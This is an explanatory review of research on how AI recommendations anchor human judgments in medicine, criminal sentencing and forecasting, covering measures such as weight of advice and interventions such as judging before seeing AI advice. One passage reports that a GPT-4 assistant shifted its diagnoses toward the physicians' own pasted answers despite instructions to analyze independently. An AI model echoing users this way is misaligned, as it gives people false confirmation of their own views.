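# Anchoring on AI recommendations in human decision making

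## What does it mean to anchor on an AI recommendation, and when is it a mistake?

Anchoring occurs when a value or answer that a person has already seen, such as an AI recommendation, pulls their later judgment toward it. Suppose a stock manager has to forecast how many crates of a product her shop will sell next week, and her planning software shows a forecast of 60. She looks at last year's sales, thinks about the weather and enters 55. If the software had shown 30, she might have entered 38 after looking at the same records. Whether she made a mistake depends on what she would have forecast without the software, and on how accurate she and the software usually are.

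Psychologists studied this pull long before it became a concern with AI. In the best-known experiment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune, numbered 0 to 100, that was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

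The anchoring index puts a number on this. It divides the difference between the two groups' answers by the difference between the two anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 would mean that the wheel made no difference, and an index of 1 would mean that the two groups' answers were as far apart as the numbers on the wheel. Because the index compares two anchored groups, it cannot show how far either group moved from what it would have answered without an anchor. To measure this, Jacowitz and Kahneman added a calibration group in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, which estimated the same quantities without seeing an anchor. They set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers.

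### Why an earlier number pulls a later estimate

In Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, people start from the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too soon. The anchor can come from a person's own partial calculation. They gave high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median answer was 2,250. Students who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and then extrapolated too little.

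If adjusting away from an anchor takes effort, people should adjust less when that effort is harder to make. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, review evidence that time pressure, mental load and alcohol all reduce adjustment. They argue that stopping early can be rational, because each further adjustment takes time and eventually the extra accuracy is not worth the wait. In two experiments, they found that people adjusted less when taking longer was penalized and more when errors were penalized, whether the anchor came from the experimenter or from the participants themselves.

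A rival explanation, from Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler, attributes the effect to memory. Thinking about whether the answer might be 60 brings to mind facts that fit 60, such as the busy week before a holiday, and the manager then bases her estimate on those facts. This account gained support because paying people for accuracy usually failed to weaken the effect of anchors supplied by an experimenter, as would be expected if the cause were lack of effort. Later work found that incentives do increase adjustment when people know in which direction to adjust. The two explanations are compatible, as *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* notes, so evidence for one does not rule out the other.

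People may also treat the anchor as information. If someone asks whether a river is longer or shorter than 800 kilometers, the listener can reasonably suspect that the answer is close to 800, since few people pick such numbers at random. *Anchoring effects in the assessment of papers* quotes Mussweiler and colleagues, who call this conversational inference.

Only this last explanation gives the manager a good reason to move towards 60, because software that is usually close provides evidence about next week's sales. A manager who stops adjusting early saves time, and she may be right to do so, but her forecast still leans towards whatever number came first, good or bad. The same is true of a manager who remembers a one-sided set of weeks.

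The wheel experiment is therefore an awkward model for AI advice. The wheel carries no information about the United Nations, so any influence it has on the answer is an error. Collins (2025) argues in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* that an AI system's estimate gives its user something to reason from. A forecasting system's estimate should have some influence on the answer, and the dispute is over how much. All three mechanisms can operate at once, and a final answer of 55 doesn't show which of them produced it.

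### Automation bias, confirmation bias and overreliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends, or to miss what it fails to flag, instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to an error of commission, as when the manager orders 600 crates because she doesn't question a misplaced digit in the software. It can also lead to an error of omission, as when the software gives no warning that a supplier has closed and she never checks. Anchoring cannot easily explain the omission, because there was no value on the screen for her to stay close to. Anchoring also doesn't require a machine or trust in one, since people have anchored on a number from a spun wheel. It usually shifts a judgment only partway toward the anchor, while automation bias in its plain form means accepting the output whole.

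Researchers do not always distinguish anchoring from automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) describe anchoring as a facet of automation bias and use a single measure of reliance on the AI as a proxy for both. This measure works for identifying who relies on the AI most, but it does little to explain why, since a pathologist who adjusts too little and one who never checked can get the same score.

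In confirmation bias, people who already have a hypothesis look for supporting evidence, read ambiguous findings as support and discount what does not fit. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, place anchoring earlier, at the point where a person first weighs a piece of information. They were responding to an experiment in which a patient's suggested diagnosis swayed physicians, an effect that had been reported as anchoring. They accept the result but point out that a suggested disease, unlike an arbitrary number, gives the doctor a hypothesis to confirm. Without knowing what the doctors suspected beforehand, nobody can tell which process was at work.

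Anchoring on an AI diagnosis is also hard to tell apart from confirmation bias, because a diagnosis is a meaningful hypothesis. If the doctor next orders only tests that could support the AI's diagnosis, and none that could rule it out, that suggests confirmation bias. But the boundary is still blurred, because if Strack and Mussweiler are right that anchors work by making agreeing facts easier to recall, then anchoring is partly a selective search of memory.

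Overreliance, by contrast, names a behavior and leaves the cause open. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines it as accepting incorrect AI advice, and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also treats overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling, and lists automation bias among its possible causes. Following AI advice counts as overreliance only when that advice is wrong. Someone who follows a system that is right nine times in ten will therefore overrely on it in some of the cases where it is wrong, even though following it may be the best policy open to them.

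### Staying near the AI's answer and moving towards it

The word "anchoring" covers two situations. In an AI-first workflow, the person sees the AI's answer before or while judging the case, and anchoring means staying too close to that answer. In a human-first workflow, the person records a judgment, then sees the AI's answer and may revise. Some authors use "anchoring" here to mean moving towards the AI's answer.

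*The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a procedure of this second type that doesn't involve AI. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of babies born per day in France. The researchers multiplied each person's answer by a factor between 0.2 and 1.8 to produce an anchor. Participants later saw this anchor and estimated again. The researchers scored anchoring bias by how far the second answer moved from the first towards the anchor.

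But in a human-first workflow, the first value is the person's own. People do anchor on values they produce themselves. When asked for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest, for example, many recall 100°C and adjust downwards. Yaniv (2012) argues that people who already hold an opinion give other people's opinions less weight than their own. A manager who wrote down 40, saw a recommendation of 60 and settled on 44 might well be anchored on 40. This distinction affects how to read the research as a whole, because 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used a sequential procedure, in which the human answer usually comes first.

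### How much weight the AI's answer deserves

Human-first studies usually measure the pull by the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the manager first writes 40, sees the software's 60 and changes her forecast to 50, the weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The weight is below 0 if she moves away from the advice and above 1 if she overshoots it. It is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice.

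The weight of advice and the anchoring index are closely related. If everyone has the same first estimate in mind and gives an anchor the same weight, say 0.36, then two groups whose anchors are 55 points apart will give answers about 20 points apart, so the anchoring index is also 0.36.

But an average weight can hide differences in how people use advice. A mean of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moves halfway toward the advice, or from one in which half adopt it and half ignore it. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analyzed more than 100,000 observations from 49 advice-taking studies in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, using a model that separates these responses. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people declined the advice outright more often than they compromised.

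The weight also doesn't show whether the advice helped. If the shop sells 42 crates, the manager's move from 40 to 50 raises her error from 2 to 8, but if it sells 58, the same move cuts her error from 18 to 8.

To judge the move fairly, one has to ask what weight would work best over many weeks. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, give the answer for two estimates that are independent and unbiased, meaning that their errors are unrelated and neither tends to run high or low. Put weight *a* on the AI and 1 − *a* on the human. The error variance (the average squared miss) of the combined forecast is then

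(1 − *a*)² × human error variance + *a*² × AI error variance

and it is smallest when

*a* = human error variance / (human error variance + AI error variance)

Forecasts from two equally accurate forecasters should get equal weight. If the human's error variance is three times the adviser's, the advice should get 75% of the weight. If the manager's forecast errors have a standard deviation of 12 crates and the software's have one of 6, the variances are 144 and 36, and the best weight on the software's forecast is 144 / (144 + 36) = 0.8.

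| Weight on the software | Standard deviation of the final error, in crates |
|---|---|
| 0 (own forecast only) | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 |
| 0.8 | 5.4 |
| 1 (software only) | 6.0 |

A weight of 0.5 would thus be too low and would serve her worse than copying the software. It would also be an easy mistake to make. Bednarik and Schultze examine what happens when people misjudge their relative skill. If the manager believes that the software's error variance is three-quarters of hers when it is actually a quarter, the same formula gives a weight of about 0.57.

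The benchmark changes if the manager and the software tend to make the same errors, as they may if both rely on last year's sales. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the best weight on the software's forecast in this example rises to 1, and her own forecast adds nothing. The right weight is lower in weeks when she knows something the software does not, such as plans for a street festival outside the shop. The formula also assumes that she made her own estimate before seeing the AI's, so it does not directly apply when she sees the AI's first.

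Even so, it shows that people can err in either direction. Older experiments found that people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice on average, a figure Rosbach and colleagues take from 2009 work by Jack Soll and Richard Larrick. Later estimates are somewhat higher but still below half. That is too little when the adviser is as good as the person being advised, and it falls even further short when the adviser is better.

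### What a study needs in order to show bias

Shifting towards the AI's answer does not by itself show bias. Rosbach and colleagues treat a positive weight on the AI's output as evidence of anchoring bias, but by the benchmark above, a weight of zero would be more surprising for any system with some skill.

A study needs at least a baseline, either the same people's answers before they see the AI or the answers of a comparable group that never sees it. Martínez and Martínez also call for neutral anchors, such as telling a doctor that this is the 47th patient of the day. If that number shifts the diagnosis, the shift is a mistake, because the number gives the doctor no useful information about the patient. The same reasoning applies to the experiment in which judges rolled loaded dice before proposing a sentence.

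The test is more demanding for real AI advice. Researchers have to know the correct answers, measure how accurate the people and the system each are alone, and check how far their errors overlap. They can then compare the weight people gave the advice with the weight they should have given it. They need cases where the AI is right as well as cases where it is wrong, because any trust in the system will look like a mistake in a study that includes only its errors. They should also tell participants how accurate the system really is. Collins objects that people who follow an AI because an experimenter overstated its record are acting reasonably on what they were told.

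Another check is to vary whether people see the AI's forecast before or after thinking about the case themselves. Someone who combined the case and the forecast properly would reach the same number either way. If two similar groups see identical material and their final answers differ only because of the order, at least one group is giving some value too much or too little weight, and the correct answers can then show which.

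## How strongly do AI recommendations pull doctors, legal decision makers and forecasters?

In the experiments that measured the pull of AI advice, people usually moved their answers between a third and two-thirds of the way toward it. It is harder to say whether that is too far, because few of the experiments used a working AI system with its natural errors, and even fewer compared the weight people gave the advice with the weight it deserved. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can test practicing specialists on cases with known answers.

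### Medicine

In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

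Both figures in each pair come from AI-assisted readings, so the difference between them combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this and similar studies and concludes that they do not establish how large the harm from relying on AI is or how long it lasts.

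Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI system, so the errors in the study were ones the system actually made. Their 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of cells that were tumor cells in each of 20 images, first without the AI and then, at least two weeks later, with its estimates shown. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, the experts judged half of the images under a 10-second countdown.

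The study measured the pull with a normalized version of the weight of advice:

normalized weight = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

The mean was 0.51 overall, 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. This version lies between 0 and 1 but ignores direction. An expert who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and then answers 30% has moved away from the AI but still scores 10 / (10 + 30) = 0.25. People rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, so part of the 0.51 is probably ordinary inconsistency. A regression that accounts for direction put the weight on the AI at 0.44 overall, 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. The 0.44 may still be a little high, because a second look at an image can bring an expert's estimate closer to an accurate AI's even if the AI has no influence, and no group judged the images twice unaided.

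The AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Rosbach's team also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumor cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 67 of the 560 assisted judgments, an expert switched to the AI's side of that line. The switch turned a right answer wrong 38 times (7% of all assisted judgments) and a wrong answer right 29 times, so these switches reduced the number of correct classifications even though the mean error fell. Harmful switches were no more frequent with the countdown, but the mean error in those cases was larger, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it.

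The 7% also understates how often the experts gave in to wrong AI advice, because its denominator includes all the judgments in which the AI was right. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues, at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, counted only cases with wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps showing which parts of the image the AI had focused on. The readings were at least a month apart. The recommendations came from a real AI, but the researchers shifted 30% of them by one category without telling the radiologists.

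With the plain AI, the radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding and in 33.9% when they saw it after a first reading. The second figure is better evidence of influence because it counts radiologists who abandoned a correct answer they had already recorded, while those who saw the wrong advice first might have made the same mistake without it. The least experienced radiologists followed the advice most often, in 41.7% of cases when they saw it first, but the most experienced still followed it in 30.0%.

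Heatmaps cut the two rates to 17.8% and 17.2%. They may have helped the radiologists spot errors, since a heatmap centered on healthy tissue is a reason to doubt the AI. But the radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice before they saw the heatmaps. The raw counts for AI-first cases also imply that heatmaps multiplied the odds of following wrong advice by about 0.38, while the adjusted estimate is 0.56, a smaller benefit. Half of the mammograms showed cancer and the AI erred far more often than a deployed system would, so the researchers do not present their rates as estimates for real screening.

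In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), 10 readers from the British screening program interpreted 60 mammograms with and without a commercial AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. But on the 14 cancer-free cases that the AI wrongly flagged, the readers raised fewer false alarms with the AI than without it.

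A much larger experiment found that radiologists gave AI too little weight, whereas the results above might suggest that they generally lean on it too heavily. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw a real AI's probabilities for possible diseases. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, judged against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average, while seeing the clinical history did.

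The radiologists shifted their own probabilities towards the AI's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues checked whether they shifted by the right amount by comparing them with an ideal reasoner, who knows how informative the radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction are and how much their information overlaps. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction less weight than this reasoner would. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both drew on the same X-ray.

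This second mistake explains how people can underweight advice and still be worse off for having seen it. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of having a disease, or odds of 1 to 9. A faint shadow on the X-ray triples the odds to 3 to 9, a 25% chance. The AI reports a higher risk too, but only because it picked up the same shadow, so the right answer is still 25%. A radiologist who treats the AI's report as fresh evidence and triples the odds again arrives at 50%. If she discounts the report and multiplies the odds by only 1.7, she still arrives at about 36%.

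In Agarwal's model, underweighting alone never makes AI assistance harmful, but this double counting can. The predictions helped when the AI was highly confident or the radiologist was unsure, and did harm when the AI was uncertain or the radiologist was confident. The study concludes that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

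The mammography results are compatible with this, because a radiologist can trust an accurate system too little overall and still accept some of its errors. Dratsch and Pesapane measured what happened when the advice was wrong, while Agarwal's team tested whether radiologists gave the advice the right weight across a series of cases.

### Law

Well before the debate about risk software in court, psychologists had shown that irrelevant numbers sway legal professionals. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had legal professionals roll loaded dice to set the prosecution's sentencing demand in a shoplifting case. The average sentence they gave was five months after a low roll and eight months after a high one. Experience did not reduce the effect. In a further study, incriminating arguments came to mind more easily after a high demand than after a low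 one, as the memory explanation of anchoring predicts. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2026) report in *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging* that even a street address influenced the numerical judgments of 563 judges.

A risk score is meant to be informative, unlike dice or a street address. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in many US state courts, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Two online experiments tested how its scores affect laypeople's judgments. In both, participants read profiles of 40 real defendants from Florida, rated their risk and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years.

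The first experiment had 225 participants in three groups. Participants who did not see the COMPAS score made correct predictions 54.2% of the time, and those who saw the real score did so 51.0% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. COMPAS alone was correct 65.0% of the time, so participants could have done better by following it. A third group saw the score with a written warning and was correct 53.5% of the time, which again was not significantly different. In the warning, which followed wording from the Wisconsin Supreme Court, participants read that studies had questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk. The warning contained nothing about how accurate the scores were, so there was little reason to expect it to improve predictions.

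In the second experiment, one group saw COMPAS scores lowered by three points and another saw them raised by three, within the limits of the scale. The average risk rating was 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second, and the reported anchoring index, averaged over the 40 defendants, was 56.7%. The scores therefore strongly influenced ratings, even though the real scores had left accuracy unchanged. One reason may be that accuracy depended on yes-or-no predictions, and a participant can rate a defendant two points higher without changing that prediction. Changed predictions can also cancel out when some become right and others become wrong.

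*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews evidence from real courts, mostly in the United States, and finds that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges frequently override the tools' recommendations.

Risk scores can pull strongly on ratings in the laboratory and still have a weak effect in court, partly because the studies make different comparisons. The second COMPAS experiment compared two scores for the same defendant that were six points apart, or somewhat less near the ends of the scale. Introducing a tool in court gives judges a score where they had none, and that score will often be close to what the judge already thought. If a judge would have rated a defendant 6 and the tool also gives a 6, the judge's rating will stay the same however strongly scores pull on it.

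The outcome also differs, because judges release or detain someone rather than submit a rating from 0 to 10. A change in perceived risk matters only if it changes that decision. Judges may also weigh aims that a forecast of reoffending does not settle, such as deterrence and retribution, and they can have information that the software lacks, such as signs of remorse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that experiments leave out much of the information real judges have, and that it is hard to establish in field studies what would have happened without the tool.

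Judges who often override recommendations may still be anchored by them. For example, a judge who rejects a recommendation to detain may set stricter release conditions than she would have without it. It is also unclear how often the overrides improve decisions.

### Forecasting

An AI's forecast is hard to check because forecasters often have to commit before anyone can know the outcome. Shortly before the 2024 Olympic Games, Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues asked 273 people, recruited largely through coaches, teams and sports mailing lists, to estimate a team's chance of winning in football, handball and field hockey matches (*Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, 2026). For some matches, participants first saw a probability labeled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. The researchers had produced all of these probabilities themselves by moving realistic ones, based on betting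 odds, somewhat up or down.

The high and low values were about 15 percentage points apart on average and shifted participants' estimates by 4.75 points, an anchoring index of roughly 0.32. The shift was 1.32 points smaller with the expert label than with the AI label, but this difference was not statistically significant. Participants were about 0.1 points more confident on a six-point scale when the number had the AI label.

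Participants also misjudged how easily they were influenced. About half said afterwards that neither source had been helpful, yet the high and low values still moved this group's estimates by 2.7 points. However, the realistic probabilities behind the displayed values predicted the results better than participants did without help, so giving more weight to the numbers might well have improved their forecasts.

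In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 participants play the City Manager Game as part of a university course assignment. The game used a human-first workflow in which players forecast a quantity each round, such as the number of applications to a city grant program, then saw advice and gave a final forecast. The researchers wrote the advice beforehand, so no live AI was involved here either. They presented it as coming from the city's own AI system ("enterprise AI"), an outside AI assistant ("personal AI") or a human expert.

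When participants saw one source at a time, they gave a weight of 0.65 to enterprise AI and 0.55 each to personal AI and the human expert in their final forecasts. These estimates pool all the rounds, and rounds with a larger gap between the first forecast and the advice count for more. Averaging the ordinary weight of advice across participants gives 0.38 for enterprise AI, 0.41 for personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert, which puts enterprise AI last. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that people favor one source over another. When participants saw both AI recommendations together, they put a weight of 0.37 on enterprise AI and 0.28 on personal AI, and kept 0.35 for their own first forecast.

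That last share was probably too large. In the final four rounds, the two AI recommendations were sometimes adjusted to err by the same amount in opposite directions, so their average was exactly right. Participants were not told this, and they still missed by 24.9 on average. Without the adjustment, they missed by 30.3, while a simple average of the two recommendations would have missed by 25.0. Using the advice had improved their first forecasts, but in these rounds they would have done better by dropping their own estimates and averaging the two recommendations.

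### Comparing the three fields

| Experiment | Participants | Advice | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | Pathology experts | Real AI with its natural errors | 0.51 (normalized weight) |
| COMPAS with shifted scores | Laypeople online | Real scores moved by three points | 0.57 (anchoring index) |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Mostly people involved in the sports | Researchers' numbers with an AI or expert label | About 0.32 (anchoring index) |
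| Liu and Sinchaisri | Participants in a university course | Researchers' numbers with an AI or expert label | 0.38 to 0.44 (average weight of advice) |

In all three fields, people typically moved part of the way toward the advice. The figures cannot show which field has the strongest pull, because the studies used different measures and different kinds of participants. The medical study is the only one in the table that tested professionals with a working AI. The COMPAS participants were not judges, and the forecasters saw invented advice.

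Experience seems to matter more in medicine than in law. Senior radiologists and pathologists relied less on the AI than junior ones did, while dice rolls influenced experienced legal professionals as much as anyone else. This is probably because a specialist can often see in the image why a suggestion is wrong, whereas prison sentences of five and eight months may both be defensible.

The fields also differ in whether people can discover their mistakes. A biopsy can show a radiologist that the AI was wrong, and a sports forecaster finds out when the match ends. A judge who detains a defendant because of a high risk score will not find out whether that person would have reoffended if released.

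## Do more time, delayed advice or advice on request reduce anchoring?

Each of these measures can make people agree with an AI less often, but that helps only if they mainly stop following its bad advice. A doctor who becomes more suspicious of all the AI's advice will reject more of its mistakes but also more of its correct findings. The most promising measure so far is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's, but it has not helped in every study.

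### More time

If people anchor because they stop adjusting too soon, extra time should weaken the effect. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Deciding Fast and Slow* by asking people to predict, with an AI's help, whether students would pass a class.

Their model of anchoring starts from Bayes' rule, which describes how to update a belief on new evidence. For a yes-or-no question, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds:

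odds of a pass = prior odds × evidence from the student's record × (evidence from the AI's prediction)ᵝ

A rational person uses an exponent β of 1. Someone who anchors on the AI has a β above 1 and so gives its prediction too much weight. The other terms can have exponents too, and an exponent above 1 on the prior odds represents confirmation bias.

Suppose the prior odds are even, a student's record makes failing twice as likely as passing, and the AI predicts a pass. If the AI is right 60% of the time, its prediction multiplies the odds of a pass by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The odds are then 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so a rational person predicts that the student will fail. For a person with a β of 2, the odds are 0.5 × 1.5² ≈ 1.13, so they predict a pass.

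The researchers did not measure β directly. They used the rate of agreement with the AI, which rises with β in the model.

In their first experiment, 47 online workers practiced on 15 students with feedback and then judged 36 more with the AI's prediction on the screen. To induce anchoring, the researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases on which it was that accurate. The predictions in the main task were 58.3% accurate, partly because the researchers had reversed eight correct ones. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case and could not move on early.

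Disagreement with the reversed predictions rose from 48% at 10 seconds to 67% at 25 seconds. On the other cases it stayed near 10% at every time limit, so extra time seems to have helped people reject bad advice without making them more suspicious of advice in general. But the evidence is weak. The estimated increase was about 1 percentage point per second (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8), and Collins suspects an error in the 10% figure because it is so low. The reversed predictions were also probably easier to catch than an AI's natural mistakes, since a simple statistical model had judged the same students correctly from the same information.

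The second experiment, with 479 people, used the AI's natural mistakes. The researchers withheld three useful facts about each student from the AI, including weekly study hours, so that participants had information it lacked. The AI was right about 60% of the time. One policy gave people more time when the AI's confidence was low and less when it was high. In theory this is the best way to divide a fixed amount of time, provided that extra time raises accuracy when the AI's confidence is low and reduces accuracy when it is high.

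| Group | Seconds per case | Accuracy overall | Accuracy where the AI was wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, constant time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 25 if unsure, 10 if confident | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 25 if unsure, 10 if confident | 61.9% | 43.8% |

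The extra time did little by itself. When the AI was wrong and unsure, people with 25 seconds were right 37.5% of the time, about the same as people with 17.5 seconds. Accuracy reached 43.8% only when the screen also showed whether the AI's confidence was low or high. No group saw the confidence level without the change in timing, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, but the confidence level probably accounted for most of the improvement. Even the group that saw it did much worse on these cases than people without AI.

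Overall accuracy nevertheless hardly differed between the groups. An equation in the paper explains how this can happen. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *a* the rate at which people agree with it when it is right, and *b* the rate at which they agree when it is wrong. With only two possible answers, people are correct when they agree with a right prediction or disagree with a wrong one:

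accuracy = *a* × *p* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*)

Suppose the AI is right 60% of the time, and a new procedure lowers *a*, the share of its correct predictions that people follow, from 0.90 to 0.80, and *b*, the share of its wrong predictions that they follow, from 0.65 to 0.50. Accuracy stays at 68%, because 0.90 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.4 and 0.80 × 0.6 + 0.50 × 0.4 both equal 0.68. People reject many more of the AI's mistakes, but they also reject more of its correct predictions, which are more common. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the same change lowers accuracy from 81.8% to 75.5%. If *p* is the share of the AI's predictions that are correct, the procedure must lower *b* by *p* / (1 − *p*) times as much as it lowers *a* to break even. This ratio is 1.5 for the weaker AI and about 5.7 for the better one.

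This is the study behind Collins's objection that people who trust an AI's overstated record are acting reasonably. The practice cases had even supported the 85% figure. The model supports this objection. For someone who believes the 85% figure, the AI's prediction multiplies the odds by 0.85 / 0.15 ≈ 5.7. In the example above, the odds of a pass become 0.5 × 5.7 ≈ 2.8, so a perfectly rational person with a β of 1 sides with the AI. If an observer assumed this person knew the true accuracy of 60%, they would need a β of about 4.3 to explain the same odds.

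The objection is a good reason not to treat a high rate of agreement as bias, but it does not explain why the same people disagreed with the AI more when they had more time, since the stated accuracy was the same throughout. Extra time seemed to have an effect in the first experiment, but perhaps not on anchoring. With 25 seconds, people may read the student's record better, which would strengthen the evidence from the record and leave β unchanged. Checking this would have required a group that made the same predictions without AI under each time limit.

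Collins also points out that if the AI had really been 85% accurate, people would more likely have relied on it too little than too much. More time therefore seems to help people catch mistakes they can recognize, but neither experiment shows that it improves decisions overall.

### Delayed advice

Seeing an AI's output before the evidence rather than after it can change what people conclude. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people AI summaries of product reviews along with some of the reviews themselves. The summaries swayed opinions more when people saw them before the reviews than after. But there is no correct opinion of a product such as a dog leash or a camera, so the experiment cannot show which order led to better judgments.

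In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis. The AI gave a confidence level for every finding and flagged those at 60% or above.

Human-first readers reported 65% of the flagged findings, compared with 71% for AI-first readers. The flag itself seems to have influenced readers. A finding at 61% confidence is barely more likely to be real than one at 59%, yet crossing the 60% threshold for a flag raised the estimated chance of a reader reporting it by 24 percentage points in the AI-first group and 11 points in the human-first group. The difference between the groups came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health.

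The study also compared accuracy on the findings for which its correct answers were most reliable. When the AI was wrong, human-first readers were right 66% of the time and AI-first readers 62%. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. The delay seems to have lowered agreement with both good and bad advice. With so few readers, these gaps could easily be due to chance. If they are real, the human-first workflow would be more accurate only if the AI were right less than two-thirds of the time, and this AI was right on 94% of all findings.

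Human-first readers changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's advice, and they kept about 95% of the answers that disagreed with it. Readers who revise this rarely are seldom misled by the AI's mistakes, but they also gain little from its help. Delaying the advice doesn't reliably protect people from following its mistakes, though. In Pesapane's study, radiologists followed wrong advice almost as often when they saw it after a first reading as when they saw it before one.

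Physicians who worked with a language model were more willing to revise their answers. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 physicians up to six written cases and a customized version of GPT-4. The human-first group averaged 75% before seeing the AI and 82% afterward, while the group that started with the AI averaged 85%. The difference between the groups' final averages was not statistically significant, but the AI-first group scored a significant 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps alone.

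Most of the human-first group's revisions to these decisions improved them, with scores rising in 52 cases and falling in 12. The study did not separate the AI's good advice from its bad advice, so it cannot show which order made physicians better at telling them apart.

In the human-first workflow, physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the AI's answers shifted toward theirs, even though it was told to analyze the case independently first. In a sample of cases, all three of a physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the AI had received them, compared with 3% when it had not. A physician who takes that agreement as confirmation is partly counting her own opinion twice. Designers could avoid this by having the AI produce its answer before it receives hers.

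*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for judging first. Yan randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to judge first, see the AI's recommendation first or work without AI. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In the two AI groups, six of the recommendations matched an expert panel's answers and six were plausible but wrong.

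When the recommendation was wrong, participants who judged first chose both the correct plan and the correct reason 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the AI first. When the recommendation was right, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%, not a significant difference. Judging first therefore seems to have helped participants tell good advice from bad. Taken at face value, these figures imply that judging first would raise overall accuracy as long as the AI was right less than about 94% of the time.

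That threshold is uncertain, because the results are also compatible with a modest loss when the advice is good. The same experts reviewed both the answers and the recommendations, and the scenarios were multiple-choice exercises without the pressure of a classroom. Trainees who judged first changed a wrong answer to a right one in 19.5% of the cases with good recommendations. This willingness to revise may be why judging first did them so little harm. The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, mostly kept their first answers.

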